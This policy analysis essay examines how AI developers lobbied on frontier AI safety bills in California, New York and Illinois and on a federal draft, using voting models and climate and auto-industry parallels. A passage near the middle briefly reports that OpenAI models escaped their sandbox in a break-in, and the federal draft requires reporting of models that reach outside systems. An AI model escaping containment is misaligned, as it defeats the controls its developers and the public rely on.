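Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said parts of the draft had made him "viscerally angry" and thought the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law, thezvi reports. Commerce would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer. The draft also appeared to stop states from suspending a dangerous model themselves.

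Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, quoted Anthropic's June condition for overriding state law and argued that the draft failed to meet it, because the draft was weaker than the June framework and, in places, than existing state laws. He had a strong case on evaluators and preemption. The framework was less definite about stopping a model, since it had offered court enforcement as one of several options.

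Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft was a starting point for discussion and didn't contain everything the company wanted. He said some members of Congress would reject any safety bill that didn't also limit regulation, so Anthropic had to offer them something. He defended the courts' role as a guard against abuse, but accepted that "the bar can't be so high" that nobody ever uses the power. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it might be time to reconsider them.

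Cimino also pointed to additions that critics had mentioned less. A court could halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model, and developers would have to report a model that broke out and reached outside systems. He promised that new wording on preemption would leave states a role in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model, in addition to their role in setting standards for evaluators. Anthropic was working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

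Cimino replied that the draft did not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. That is hard to reconcile with CNA's report that it prohibited every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. Both could be true if an export control only restricts who may use a model, but a court would probably have had to decide when such a restriction amounted to a suspension.

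thezvi accepted that the power to halt internal use was a big improvement, but still considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall. In his view, the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it in court later. He also saw no reason to offer a compromise when Democrats seemed about to win at least the House.

Bullock was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, though he agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He said it improved on that bill by giving auditors continuing employment and better access to information. He also saw an honest reason to limit emergency powers, since a president who disliked a particular company could abuse them. Anthropic had grounds for that fear, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its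 most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

A public commitment restrains a company much less when its lobbying is private. Anthropic drafted a weaker bill despite its June promise, but the promise gave critics a standard that the company couldn't easily dismiss, and by October 20, four days after the leak, Anthropic had told lawmakers it would rewrite the preemption clause. If Politico had not obtained the confidential draft, Anthropic could have departed from its promise without explaining itself to the public.

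### Amodei's November plan

On November 30, Amodei published an outline for a stronger law with five parts: risk assessments that also cover internal training, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a powerful model helps build its successors, and limits that tie progress in capabilities to progress in safeguards. InfoCom reports that government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing, and that the government could block a model's training or use if safeguards fell behind.

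These terms address several of the October complaints. Licensed testers would replace evaluators who certified themselves, and the government could act against a model in training. States could still go further than the federal law in most areas, and Amodei wrote that complying with that law should not protect a company from liability.

The critics may have influenced Anthropic, but other things had changed too. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in early November (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), so a company no longer needed to offer as much preemption to get a bill passed. It is also easier to be strict in an essay than in a bill. Amodei's outline leaves open how dangerous a model must be before the government can block it, which was one of the main disputes about the October draft.

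*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted it to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed with Senator Bernie Sanders a ban on AI that humans can't control.

Thezvi supported much of the plan but doubted that companies were fully keeping the promise that had started the exchange in September. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had let evaluators in but had given them less access than employees have, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. A law could require "employee-like" access, but legislators would have to define the term precisely enough for a court to tell when a company had refused to provide it.

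## How the common front breaks up

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported yearly audits in Illinois, while several industry associations, including TechNet, opposed them. Both companies belonged to TechNet in 2024. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 alongside those associations.

A company may leave a common front because it learns what a bill will cost it, or because legislators rewrite the bill. It may also leave because staying silent is awkward once a competitor has endorsed the bill, or because it discovers that a law elsewhere has already made it pay most of the cost.

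### What makes a company leave

The five developers in the earlier voting example rejected an audit standard by 3 to 2. A and B knew they would gain 3 each. C, D and E knew only that one of them would gain 3 and the other two would lose 2 each.

Suppose C now goes through a trial audit and publishes the result. If C did well, it joins A and B, and the standard passes by 3 to 2. If C did badly, D and E each have an even chance of being the remaining winner, so each expects:

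(1/2 × 3) − (1/2 × 2) = 1/2

Both then support the standard, which passes by 4 to 1. One published audit breaks up the common front whatever its result, but only because everyone knows that exactly one of the three will gain. Real developers don't know that, and they might take C's bad result as a sign that audits would go badly for everyone.

Legislators can break up the common front by amending the bill. If they cut the loss from 2 to 1, C, D and E each expect to gain 1/3 on average, and all three change sides. So a company that supports a bill after an amendment may still not know whether it will gain or lose. Legislators can also exempt a company altogether, which removes its reason to oppose the bill if it trusts the exemption to last.

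The first endorsement of a bill changes how outsiders see the developers that stay silent. While every developer is silent, outsiders learn little from the silence of any one of them. Once one developer endorses the bill, reporters can ask the others why they haven't, and the others will find it harder to argue that the duties are unworkable.

Complying with one state's law can make it cheaper for a developer to comply with a similar law elsewhere. Suppose a compliance system costs 5 units to build and 0.5 to adapt to each state. The first law costs the developer 5.5, but a second law with the same duties costs only 0.5, so the developer has less than a tenth as much reason to fight it. It may even want more states to copy the first law, since they might otherwise impose different duties. If a later law adds a new duty, such as an audit, the developer loses part of the saving.

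### California: Anthropic endorses a narrower SB 53

Opponents of SB 53 won several concessions before any developer broke with them. Amendments removed the audits planned from 2030 and cut the maximum fine. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, so the act does not protect an outside tester who reports a danger.

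The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Their letter discusses the text of September 5, 2025, the latest version at the time.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, praising it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before (Anthropic, 2025). The company also wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted approaches similar to its own, which made it harder for those companies to call the duties impractical.

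The amendments may have helped to win Anthropic over, but it still asked for the bill to make developers disclose more detail about their tests and to give regulators the power to update the rules. Legislators had just taken a similar power away from the attorney general, and a company that cared only about lighter duties would not have asked to restore it. Anthropic therefore looks more like developers A and B, which expected to gain from the start, than like an uncertain company that an amendment had reassured.

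No other frontier developer followed before the committee's hearing on September 11. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction, but only after the legislature had passed it.

OpenAI's position is harder to describe. It opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Scott Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). A year later, it was not among the registered opponents of SB 53, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that it lobbied against the bill.

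OpenAI's best-known contribution was an August 11 letter to Governor Newsom that never mentions SB 53. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Chris Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI got only a little of this. The September text let the state recognize federal incident-reporting rules at least as strict as its own, but gave no credit for signing the EU code.

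One remark in the letter is evidence against the theory that uncertainty drove OpenAI's opposition. Lehane wrote that the EU code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California", and OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign it. OpenAI can't have been very unsure what a published safety framework would cost if it was about to accept a similar duty in Europe, where the fines are much larger. It may still have worried about how California's attorney general would enforce the law.

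### New York: the RAISE Act loses its audit duty

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. CCIA and the AI Alliance opposed the New York bill. Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy work, criticized it too, so Anthropic did not support every safety bill.

Governor Hochul and the legislature then spent months negotiating changes. They dropped the audit duty and the ban on risky releases during those talks, which industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Dougherty reports that New York kept a single audit for developers when they first become large enough for the law to cover them. But Levi and colleagues describe Illinois as the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier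 AI* (2026) finds "no analog in California or New York law" for that requirement. The two law firms are probably right, because they compared the enacted texts.

By the time Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, it had been cut back to something close to SB 53, the law Newsom had signed in September. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the RAISE Act when she signed it, while still asking for a federal law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also reports that OpenAI's support for New York's version came after SB 53 became law.

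By then the bill had lost its heaviest duties, and it matched a California law that OpenAI would have to obey from January 1, 2026. Either change could have won the company over, so New York's case can't show which one mattered more.

### Illinois: SB 315 adds an audit

The Illinois bill is better evidence because it included a major duty that the other two states had dropped.

OpenAI and Anthropic started on opposite sides there. In April 2026, OpenAI backed SB 3444, the bill described earlier that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", Fortune (2026) reports.

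Anthropic supported a stricter bill that would also have made large developers report safety incidents involving children and keep a child protection plan for some chatbots. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that both companies hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and joined private talks. Senator Mary Edly-Allen had sponsored a Senate version of the stricter bill but switched to SB 315, citing "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations. SB 315 left out the child protection duties and required a yearly audit.

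OpenAI endorsed SB 315 on May 13, and Anthropic's lobbyist told a Senate committee that the company supported it too. The following week, senators delayed the bill's main deadline from 2027 to 2028, clarified who could act as an auditor, added protection for confidential information and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. Capitol News Illinois reported that the changes drew on requests from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that favors regulation. The extra year did not win OpenAI's support, because OpenAI had already endorsed the bill, unless somebody had promised the delay in private.

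TechNet kept objecting to the audits after the amendments. NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, complained that the audit broke an understanding that all three states would follow "the same framework". He also doubted that the exemption for smaller companies would protect them for long, because $500 million in revenue "is actually not that much money" in such a fast-growing industry.

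Laws in California and New York already covered most of what SB 315 required of large developers. The bill mainly added an independent audit, a yearly registration and a charge for part of the state's cost of running the law. The Illinois General Assembly's final text lets a developer comply by following a federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires equivalent independent audits. A federal rule without such audits would therefore not end the Illinois audits unless Congress overrode the state law.

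Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before 2028. A company that does so will learn how it is likely to fare while it can still ask legislators for changes, and a bad result could lead one that had supported the standards to oppose them again.

### Why OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI declined to support SB 53 in September 2025, when the bill no longer required audits. Eight months later, it endorsed an Illinois bill that borrowed much of SB 53 and added yearly audits, a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations.

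One explanation, based on Fernandez and Rodrik's voting model, is that OpenAI had learned what the duties would cost. By May 2026, California's law had applied for more than four months. Competitors had also been able to read Anthropic's compliance plan since December, when Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). But OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it already faced similar requirements in Europe, and nobody will know the cost of an Illinois audit until 2028. The model can explain why OpenAI accepted the familiar parts of SB 315, but it is a poor explanation of why OpenAI accepted the audit.

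Weaker duties are a good explanation for the change since SB 1047, which could have stopped a company from releasing a model, but not for the change since SB 53, because the Illinois law is stricter than that California law. The difference in strictness was smaller when Lehane wrote to Newsom, because SB 53 probably still contained audits and a $10 million maximum fine. But OpenAI did not endorse the bill even after legislators removed the audits and lowered the fine.

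OpenAI says it wants one national standard. Its plan, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism", is to get large states to pass matching laws that Congress can later adopt. In a Politico interview that Encode reposted, he said he wanted big states to "mirror each other". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) presented the three state laws as steps toward a common baseline. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's federal blueprint would write those laws into national law.

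OpenAI's stated aim hardly changed, which supports this account. Its August 2025 letter had already asked for state rules to match national and international ones. SB 53 was the first state law of its kind and might have started a patchwork, whereas a third law that largely matched the first two would help prevent one.

Gizmodo describes the strategy as an attempt to make state rules as favorable as possible, and Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's statement that it supported SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company behaved at the time. If OpenAI cared only about making laws match, it also should have objected to the audit, as Kudon did.

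Fear of a stricter law explains the audit better. Anthropic and some Illinois legislators supported a broader bill, and Congress had failed to agree on a national law that might have replaced it. That May, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested that the company may have "seen which way the wind is blowing". About two weeks later, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* cited the Illinois bill as a result of action being blocked in Washington. If OpenAI expected Illinois to pass some law whatever it did, a yearly check against its own safety framework may have seemed a good compromise. OpenAI hasn't said this was its reasoning, and the public accounts of the negotiations don't identify whose "red lines" changed Edly-Allen's mind.

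OpenAI endorsed SB 315 two months before it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so public pressure after the break-in can't explain the endorsement. Earlier events, such as Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release, may have had some effect.

Pressure better explains what OpenAI did next. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the break-in did not trigger California's reporting duty, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The 2025 amendments, which narrowed the definition to satisfy opponents, may have caused part of that gap. On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their cybersecurity.

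In the same week, however, OpenAI wrote to Massachusetts legislators to oppose a proposal for outside evaluations every four months. If it had only been trying to look responsible after the break-in, it should have supported both.

The two had different costs for OpenAI. After the break-in, it had already begun to pay for tighter security during training and testing, which it said had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. A law requiring similar work would therefore add less to OpenAI's costs than to those of a competitor that hadn't started. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the proposal could create a "moat" that shields established developers, though he added that the protections might still be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Newsom that small companies were less able to bear compliance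 costs.

OpenAI doesn't seem to object to outside evaluation in general. Nair (2026) reports that the company endorsed California bills on independent risk assessments and standards for AI auditors on September 9. It may have objected to how often Massachusetts wanted evaluations, or to a state setting terms that no other state had.

OpenAI probably changed its position mostly because it wanted a common template, a motive that fits what it said both before and after the change. It most likely accepted an audit that the other two states had dropped because it feared a stricter bill. But several of these motives could have operated together, and each would lead OpenAI to behave differently in future.

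| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI learned what the duties cost | It becomes more or less willing to accept audits elsewhere after its own first audit |
| The duties became weaker | It opposes a copy of the Illinois law with much higher fines |
| It wants one national template | It accepts a costly duty that several large states share, but opposes a cheap one that only one state has |
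| It feared something stricter | It stops supporting such laws in states where no stricter bill could pass |
| It responded to public pressure | Its support rises after incidents, including those at other companies, and fades when the public loses interest |

The first audits should help to test the voting model. Developers will have to publish redacted copies of the reports, so outsiders could compare each company's result with its later lobbying. If the companies that did badly turn against audits in other states and those that did well support them, this would be good evidence that learning who bears the cost changes positions. If they all repeat what they said in 2026, the other explanations will look stronger.

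### Two older fronts

American companies and trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose mandatory limits on greenhouse gases. Its members included oil companies, carmakers and electricity producers. BP had left by May 1997, when its chief executive, John Browne, argued that precautions should not wait for conclusive proof of the link between greenhouse gases and climate change. Shell's American subsidiary left in 1998 and Ford in December 1999. DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and General Motors followed in early 2000.

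The scientific evidence on climate change had grown stronger, and membership had become embarrassing. Ford said that belonging to the coalition was an obstacle to the company's environmental goals. The members' interests also differed, because limits on carbon would hurt a coal company more than an oil company that sold a lot of natural gas. The coalition stopped admitting individual companies in 2000 and closed in 2002, but the United States still didn't adopt the limits. President George W. Bush had already rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that the coalition had fought.

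Carmakers split much faster. In 2017, they jointly asked the Trump administration to review Obama-era fuel economy rules. The administration proposed freezing the standards instead of merely loosening them, which risked years of litigation with California and a divided national market.

In July 2019, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to cut emissions from their new cars by about 3.7% a year. That October, General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the Trump administration in a court case over California's power to set its own rules. All seven said they wanted a single national standard, but they disagreed about how to get one.

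General Motors withdrew from the case in November 2020, less than three weeks after Joe Biden's victory became clear, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler withdrew in February 2021. After the election, the companies had a better idea of which rules they were likely to face, though they had learned nothing new about the cost of building cleaner cars. OpenAI may have made a similar calculation in Illinois.

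The comparison with carmakers fails partly because AI developers have no agreed measure of how safe a model is, whereas carmakers could measure a car's emissions and estimate the cost of reducing them. Engines also change slowly, while the lead among AI developers can shift within months, so a developer that now expects to gain from a rule may not gain when it takes effect.

AI developers also have more reason than carmakers did to want states to copy each other, because they could in principle face fifty sets of rules. Carmakers faced at most two, since federal law allows other states to adopt California's car standards but not to write their own.

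The oil companies and carmakers that left the Global Climate Coalition were leaving an organization with a single purpose. A trade association such as TechNet deals with many issues, so a developer can remain a member while supporting a bill that the association opposes. It can leave the common front on one bill and rejoin it on the next, as OpenAI did in Massachusetts.

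## Whether company positions change votes

Four frontier AI safety bills reached a governor between 2024 and 2026. All four passed both chambers by wide margins, whether the largest developers opposed them, backed them or said little. Company positions may have mattered more to the governors. One governor vetoed a bill, and another insisted on rewriting one.

### The record

The table covers six developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. A company counts as for or against a bill only if it or its chief executive took that side publicly before the final votes. Meta counts as an opponent of SB 1047 because its lobbyist attacked the bill, although it registered only "concerns". Anthropic doesn't count as a supporter because it never registered support.

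The vote counts for SB 1047 come from the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The counts for the later California and Illinois bills come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) and *IL SB0315* (2026). The New York Senate's count comes from PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025).

| Bill | Final votes | Governor's decision | Developers for | Developers against |
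|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | 1 (xAI) | 3 (Google, Meta, OpenAI) |
| SB 53, California | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | Signed September 29, 2025 | 1 (Anthropic) | 0 registered, though OpenAI lobbied against it |
| RAISE Act, New York | Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22 | Signed December 19, 2025, after agreeing on changes | 0 at the vote; 2 at the signing (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 0, though Anthropic criticized it |
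| SB 315, Illinois | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | Signed July 6, 2026 | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 0 |

Legislatures can pass safety bills even when several developers oppose them or none support them. California's legislature passed SB 1047 with half of these developers against it, and New York's passed the RAISE Act with none in favor.

The table can't show whether an endorsement added any votes. SB 315 did better than SB 1047, but it was a milder bill in a different state, and by 2026 Illinois legislators had two similar laws to copy. The table also leaves out bills that never reached a governor, over which companies may have more influence. City & State New York (2025) reports that another AI bill, aimed partly at discrimination, passed the New York Senate in the same session but died in the Assembly.

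Changes within a single bill's history are more informative. The California Senate first passed SB 1047 in May 2024, by 32–1. A committee analysis from that spring, which CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces, lists nine opponents, all associations. By the final Senate vote in August, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also objected. Nine senators voted "no", up from one in May, even though amendments had weakened the bill.

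The companies may have caused that shift, but "no" votes on SB 53 also rose, from none in May 2025 to eight in September, although no major developer registered opposition to it. Those two votes are also hard to compare because the bill changed between them. In May, it mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. Scott Wiener added the safety frameworks in July, and some senators may have disliked the longer bill.

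A California bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, so a member who doesn't vote hurts it as much as one who votes no. The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, with seven Democrats voting no and 15 members not voting. That was six votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the shortfall probably made little difference, since the legislature hasn't overridden a governor in more than four decades.

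Large margins can also exaggerate support. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) gives SB 53's Assembly vote as 45–7, but the final record has 59–7. Members can ask to add their votes after the result is clear, which probably explains the difference. Those late votes are weak evidence of how a member would have voted if the outcome had been in doubt.

### What governors and sponsors said

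The Hill reports that Governor Newsom argued in his veto message that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also feared that the bill would hold back useful innovation. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* adds that Newsom did not think it "the best approach to protecting the public".

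Newsom's objection to size thresholds resembled the one the California Chamber of Commerce had made in August. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also has size thresholds. A small but dangerous model could fall outside both bills, so this objection can't fully explain why he vetoed one and signed the other.

The economic argument may have influenced Newsom more. He wrote in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Twelve days earlier, he had told a Salesforce conference that he was worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. Companies and investors had pressed the same concern on him, but he could also have reached it on his own.

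Several things had changed by the time Newsom signed SB 53. The bill couldn't stop a model's release. It followed recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection from an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Anthropic had also endorsed it. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes the law as a way to build public trust while continuing to spur innovation. Support from a leading developer made that easier to argue, but Newsom might have signed such a mild bill without it.

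If companies influenced New York's RAISE Act, they appear to have done so after the legislature voted. The bill passed both chambers despite what City & State New York called intense last-minute lobbying. Its sponsors claimed that opponents had spent millions of dollars, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The Senate passed the bill 58–1 with a ban on risky releases, but the ban was removed in talks with Governor Hochul. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the governor can negotiate new wording in exchange for a signature and could take until the end of the year to decide. Opponents therefore had six months after the vote to persuade her.

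The Illinois sponsors said they were motivated by the dangers of AI. Senator Mary Edly-Allen wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*. Representative Daniel Didech cited a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and an attack on a water utility that used AI, Dougherty reports. Neither said that support from OpenAI or Anthropic had made a difference, but politicians rarely want to credit a company with changing their minds.

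### Information about whether a bill would work

A developer's position could change a legislator's vote by giving them information about the bill, hinting at who would gain from it, or leading them to expect money, jobs or trouble.

Suppose a legislator thinks a bill has a 50% chance of being workable. She believes a developer would oppose an unworkable bill 95% of the time, but would also oppose a workable one 80% of the time because most companies dislike regulation. One developer's opposition should then lower her estimate only to 46%, while one developer's support should raise it to 80%. If one developer supports the bill and three oppose it, her estimate should still be about 70%, provided each developer judged the bill independently.

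A single company's endorsement can therefore undo much of the effect of industry opposition on legislators who want to know whether a bill is practical. The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever legislators expect companies to oppose most bills.

An objection that applies only to some companies is no weaker when other companies support the bill. Anthropic doesn't publish its most capable models for anyone to modify, so its qualified support for SB 1047 was little evidence of whether Meta could comply. Lawmakers can also address a specific complaint after a competitor has endorsed the bill. Illinois senators clarified who could serve as an auditor under SB 315 after OpenAI and Anthropic had already backed it.

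John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, had made one of the complaints about auditors. LegiScan lists him as a sponsor of SB 315 from May 27, 2026, six days after the Senate adopted its amendments. The amendments may have satisfied him, but the Senate had already passed the bill by then, so he may also have wanted to share the credit.

### A cue about who gains

Legislators vote on far more bills than they can study. A legislator who hasn't read a bill can still ask which companies want it and whether those companies' interests match her voters' interests.

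Political scientist Arthur Lupia tested this kind of shortcut in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994). In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing measures to reform car insurance. Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls, asking about the details of the measures and the insurance industry's position on each. Voters who knew few of the details but knew what the industry wanted voted much like the best-informed voters. Voters who knew neither the details nor the industry's position voted differently.

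Lupia didn't randomly assign voters to learn the industry's position, so those who knew it may also have followed politics more closely. Legislators have staff, committee analyses and lobbyists, so they probably depend less than voters do on a single cue.

A company's position can also push votes in the opposite direction. Many Californians distrusted insurers in 1988, and for them the industry's support was a reason to vote no. A legislator who distrusts technology companies might likewise ask what OpenAI would gain from a bill it endorsed.

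When developers disagree, a legislator can no longer vote simply for or against what the industry wants. But the split makes no difference to a legislator who follows a single group. For a Republican senator who trusts the Chamber of Commerce, the Chamber's opposition is still a cue to vote no, whatever position Anthropic takes.

### Money and the threat to leave

Companies can also reward or punish legislators, for example through the industry's campaign funds. The split among developers weakens this threat because Anthropic helps pay for a rival network.

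*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet with groups of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organization randomly chose whether each request described them as donors or only as local constituents. Members of Congress and their chiefs of staff were at least three times as likely to attend when the request mentioned donations. The experiment did not measure how legislators voted afterwards.

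Relocation is a different kind of threat, because one company's support for a bill doesn't stop another from moving its own jobs. But a developer that moved would still be subject to the state's law unless it also stopped selling its models there. Critics warned that developers would withdraw their models from New York, as others had warned about SB 1047, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, replied that its burden was light.

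The threat to withdraw also becomes less credible as more states pass similar laws. Dougherty reports that Illinois lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market. A developer that left all three would lose far more than an audit could cost.

The roll call on SB 1047 does not clearly show that fear of losing jobs decided votes. Matt Haney, whose San Francisco district included OpenAI's and Anthropic's headquarters, voted for the bill. So did Marc Berman, who represented Google's home city of Mountain View. Evan Low, another Silicon Valley Democrat, voted against it. Newsom had more reason than any of them to worry about the state's economy and tax revenue.

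### Lobbying by winners and losers

The 2009 US climate bill, known as Waxman-Markey, is a closer comparison with AI than the insurance vote, because some companies expected to gain from it and others to lose. The House passed it by 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it.

In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode first estimated which listed companies stood to gain from a US cap on emissions. They used daily prices from an online betting market to track the odds that the cap would be adopted, and checked how each company's share price moved when the odds changed. If a company's shares tended to rise with the odds, investors expected it to gain. They then combined these estimates with lobbying records and a model of how spending by each side affects a bill's chances.

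"The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy" (2019) estimated that lobbying cut the Waxman-Markey climate bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. It put the expected climate damage from that drop at $60 billion. Companies that expected to gain from the bill and those that expected to lose both spent heavily, but the losers' spending was more effective.

The result suggests that a divided industry can still lower a bill's chances of passing. If this holds for AI, lobbying by a developer that expects to gain from an audit law may not cancel out lobbying by one that expects to lose as much. But the estimate covers one bill and depends on Meng and Rode's model of lobbying. Investors may also misjudge who will gain, and AI developers would be harder to judge because some aren't listed and others earn most of their money outside AI.

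### Whether a united industry wins

Mark Smith found in *American Business and Political Power* (2000) that companies are not most powerful when they all agree. He studied issues before Congress from 1953 to 1996 on which the US Chamber of Commerce had taken a position. He treated the Chamber's positions as a sign that business was united, because the Chamber tended to avoid issues that split its members.

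Congress was no more likely to side with business when business was united. The results depended much more on public opinion and on which party had won recent elections. Smith argues that issues important enough to unite all of business also attract voters' attention and divide the parties. A single industry can often do better on a narrow issue that gets little attention from anyone else.

SB 1047 partly fits this account. Nearly the whole technology industry opposed it, the fight made national news, and the legislature passed it anyway. But Smith's method can't detect bills that business kept off the agenda, and companies may also shape the public opinion that legislators follow.

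Opponents of a new law have another advantage, because they only have to keep things as they are. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues interviewed more than 300 people and followed each of 98 federal issues for four years. They chose the issues by asking randomly selected lobbyists what they were working on. On about 60% of the issues, policy didn't change at all. The side with more money won only slightly more often than the other. Defenders of existing policy could often succeed by raising doubts until Congress turned to something else.

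Most proposals fail, and they can fail even when there is no uncertainty about who will win or lose. A failed AI bill is therefore weak evidence for Fernandez and Rodrik's voting model.

SB 315 avoided the usual delays. The Senate president introduced it in 2025 as an empty placeholder bill. According to LegiScan, Edly-Allen filed its AI text on May 11, 2026, and both chambers had passed the bill by May 27. The speaker of the House became its chief House sponsor as soon as it arrived there. Opponents had little time to raise doubts about a bill that legislative leaders wanted to pass.

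Recent experiments also suggest that ordinary lobbying changes fewer minds than people assume. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) reports on four field experiments in which advocates lobbied randomly chosen legislators in two state legislatures, with no detectable effect. But a visit from an advocate puts less pressure on a legislator than a campaign by Google or OpenAI, which carries the threat of spending against the legislator at the next election.

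No published study appears to have estimated how a developer's position changes votes on an AI safety bill. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. If the experts are right, companies exert much of their influence before legislators vote.

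### When support follows success

Even a much longer table of votes would not by itself show whether endorsements change votes, because the two could go together even if endorsements had no effect. A company may endorse a bill because it expects the bill to pass, or because amendments have weakened it.

Suppose ten bills are certain to pass and ten are certain to fail. Companies want to be on good terms with the winners, so they endorse eight of the bills that will pass and one that will fail. Eight of the nine endorsed bills (89%) become law, compared with two of the other eleven (18%). This gap makes the endorsements look very influential, even though they didn't change whether any bill passed.

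In Illinois, OpenAI endorsed SB 315 on May 13, the same day a Senate committee recommended the bill's AI text by 13 to 0. OpenAI may have helped persuade the senators, but it could also see that the bill had powerful backing. Legislators join winning bills too, and more than 50 representatives signed on as sponsors the day the House voted. In New York, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support at the signing, six months after the legislature voted, so that support can't have caused the vote.

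A company's effect on votes is also hard to measure when legislators weaken a bill. If they remove a ban on risky releases, they may win over both a developer and several colleagues, who might have changed sides even if the developer had stayed silent. But if they removed the ban to get the developer's endorsement, the company influenced the law in a way that a count of votes on the final text would miss.

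To test whether company positions change votes, researchers could show state legislators the same summary of a hypothetical audit bill, with the same stated chance of passing. They would randomly assign the legislators to three groups. They would tell the first that all major developers opposed the bill, the second that one supported it and the rest opposed it, and the third nothing about the developers. Any difference in support between the groups beyond chance would come from what the legislators were told about the developers.

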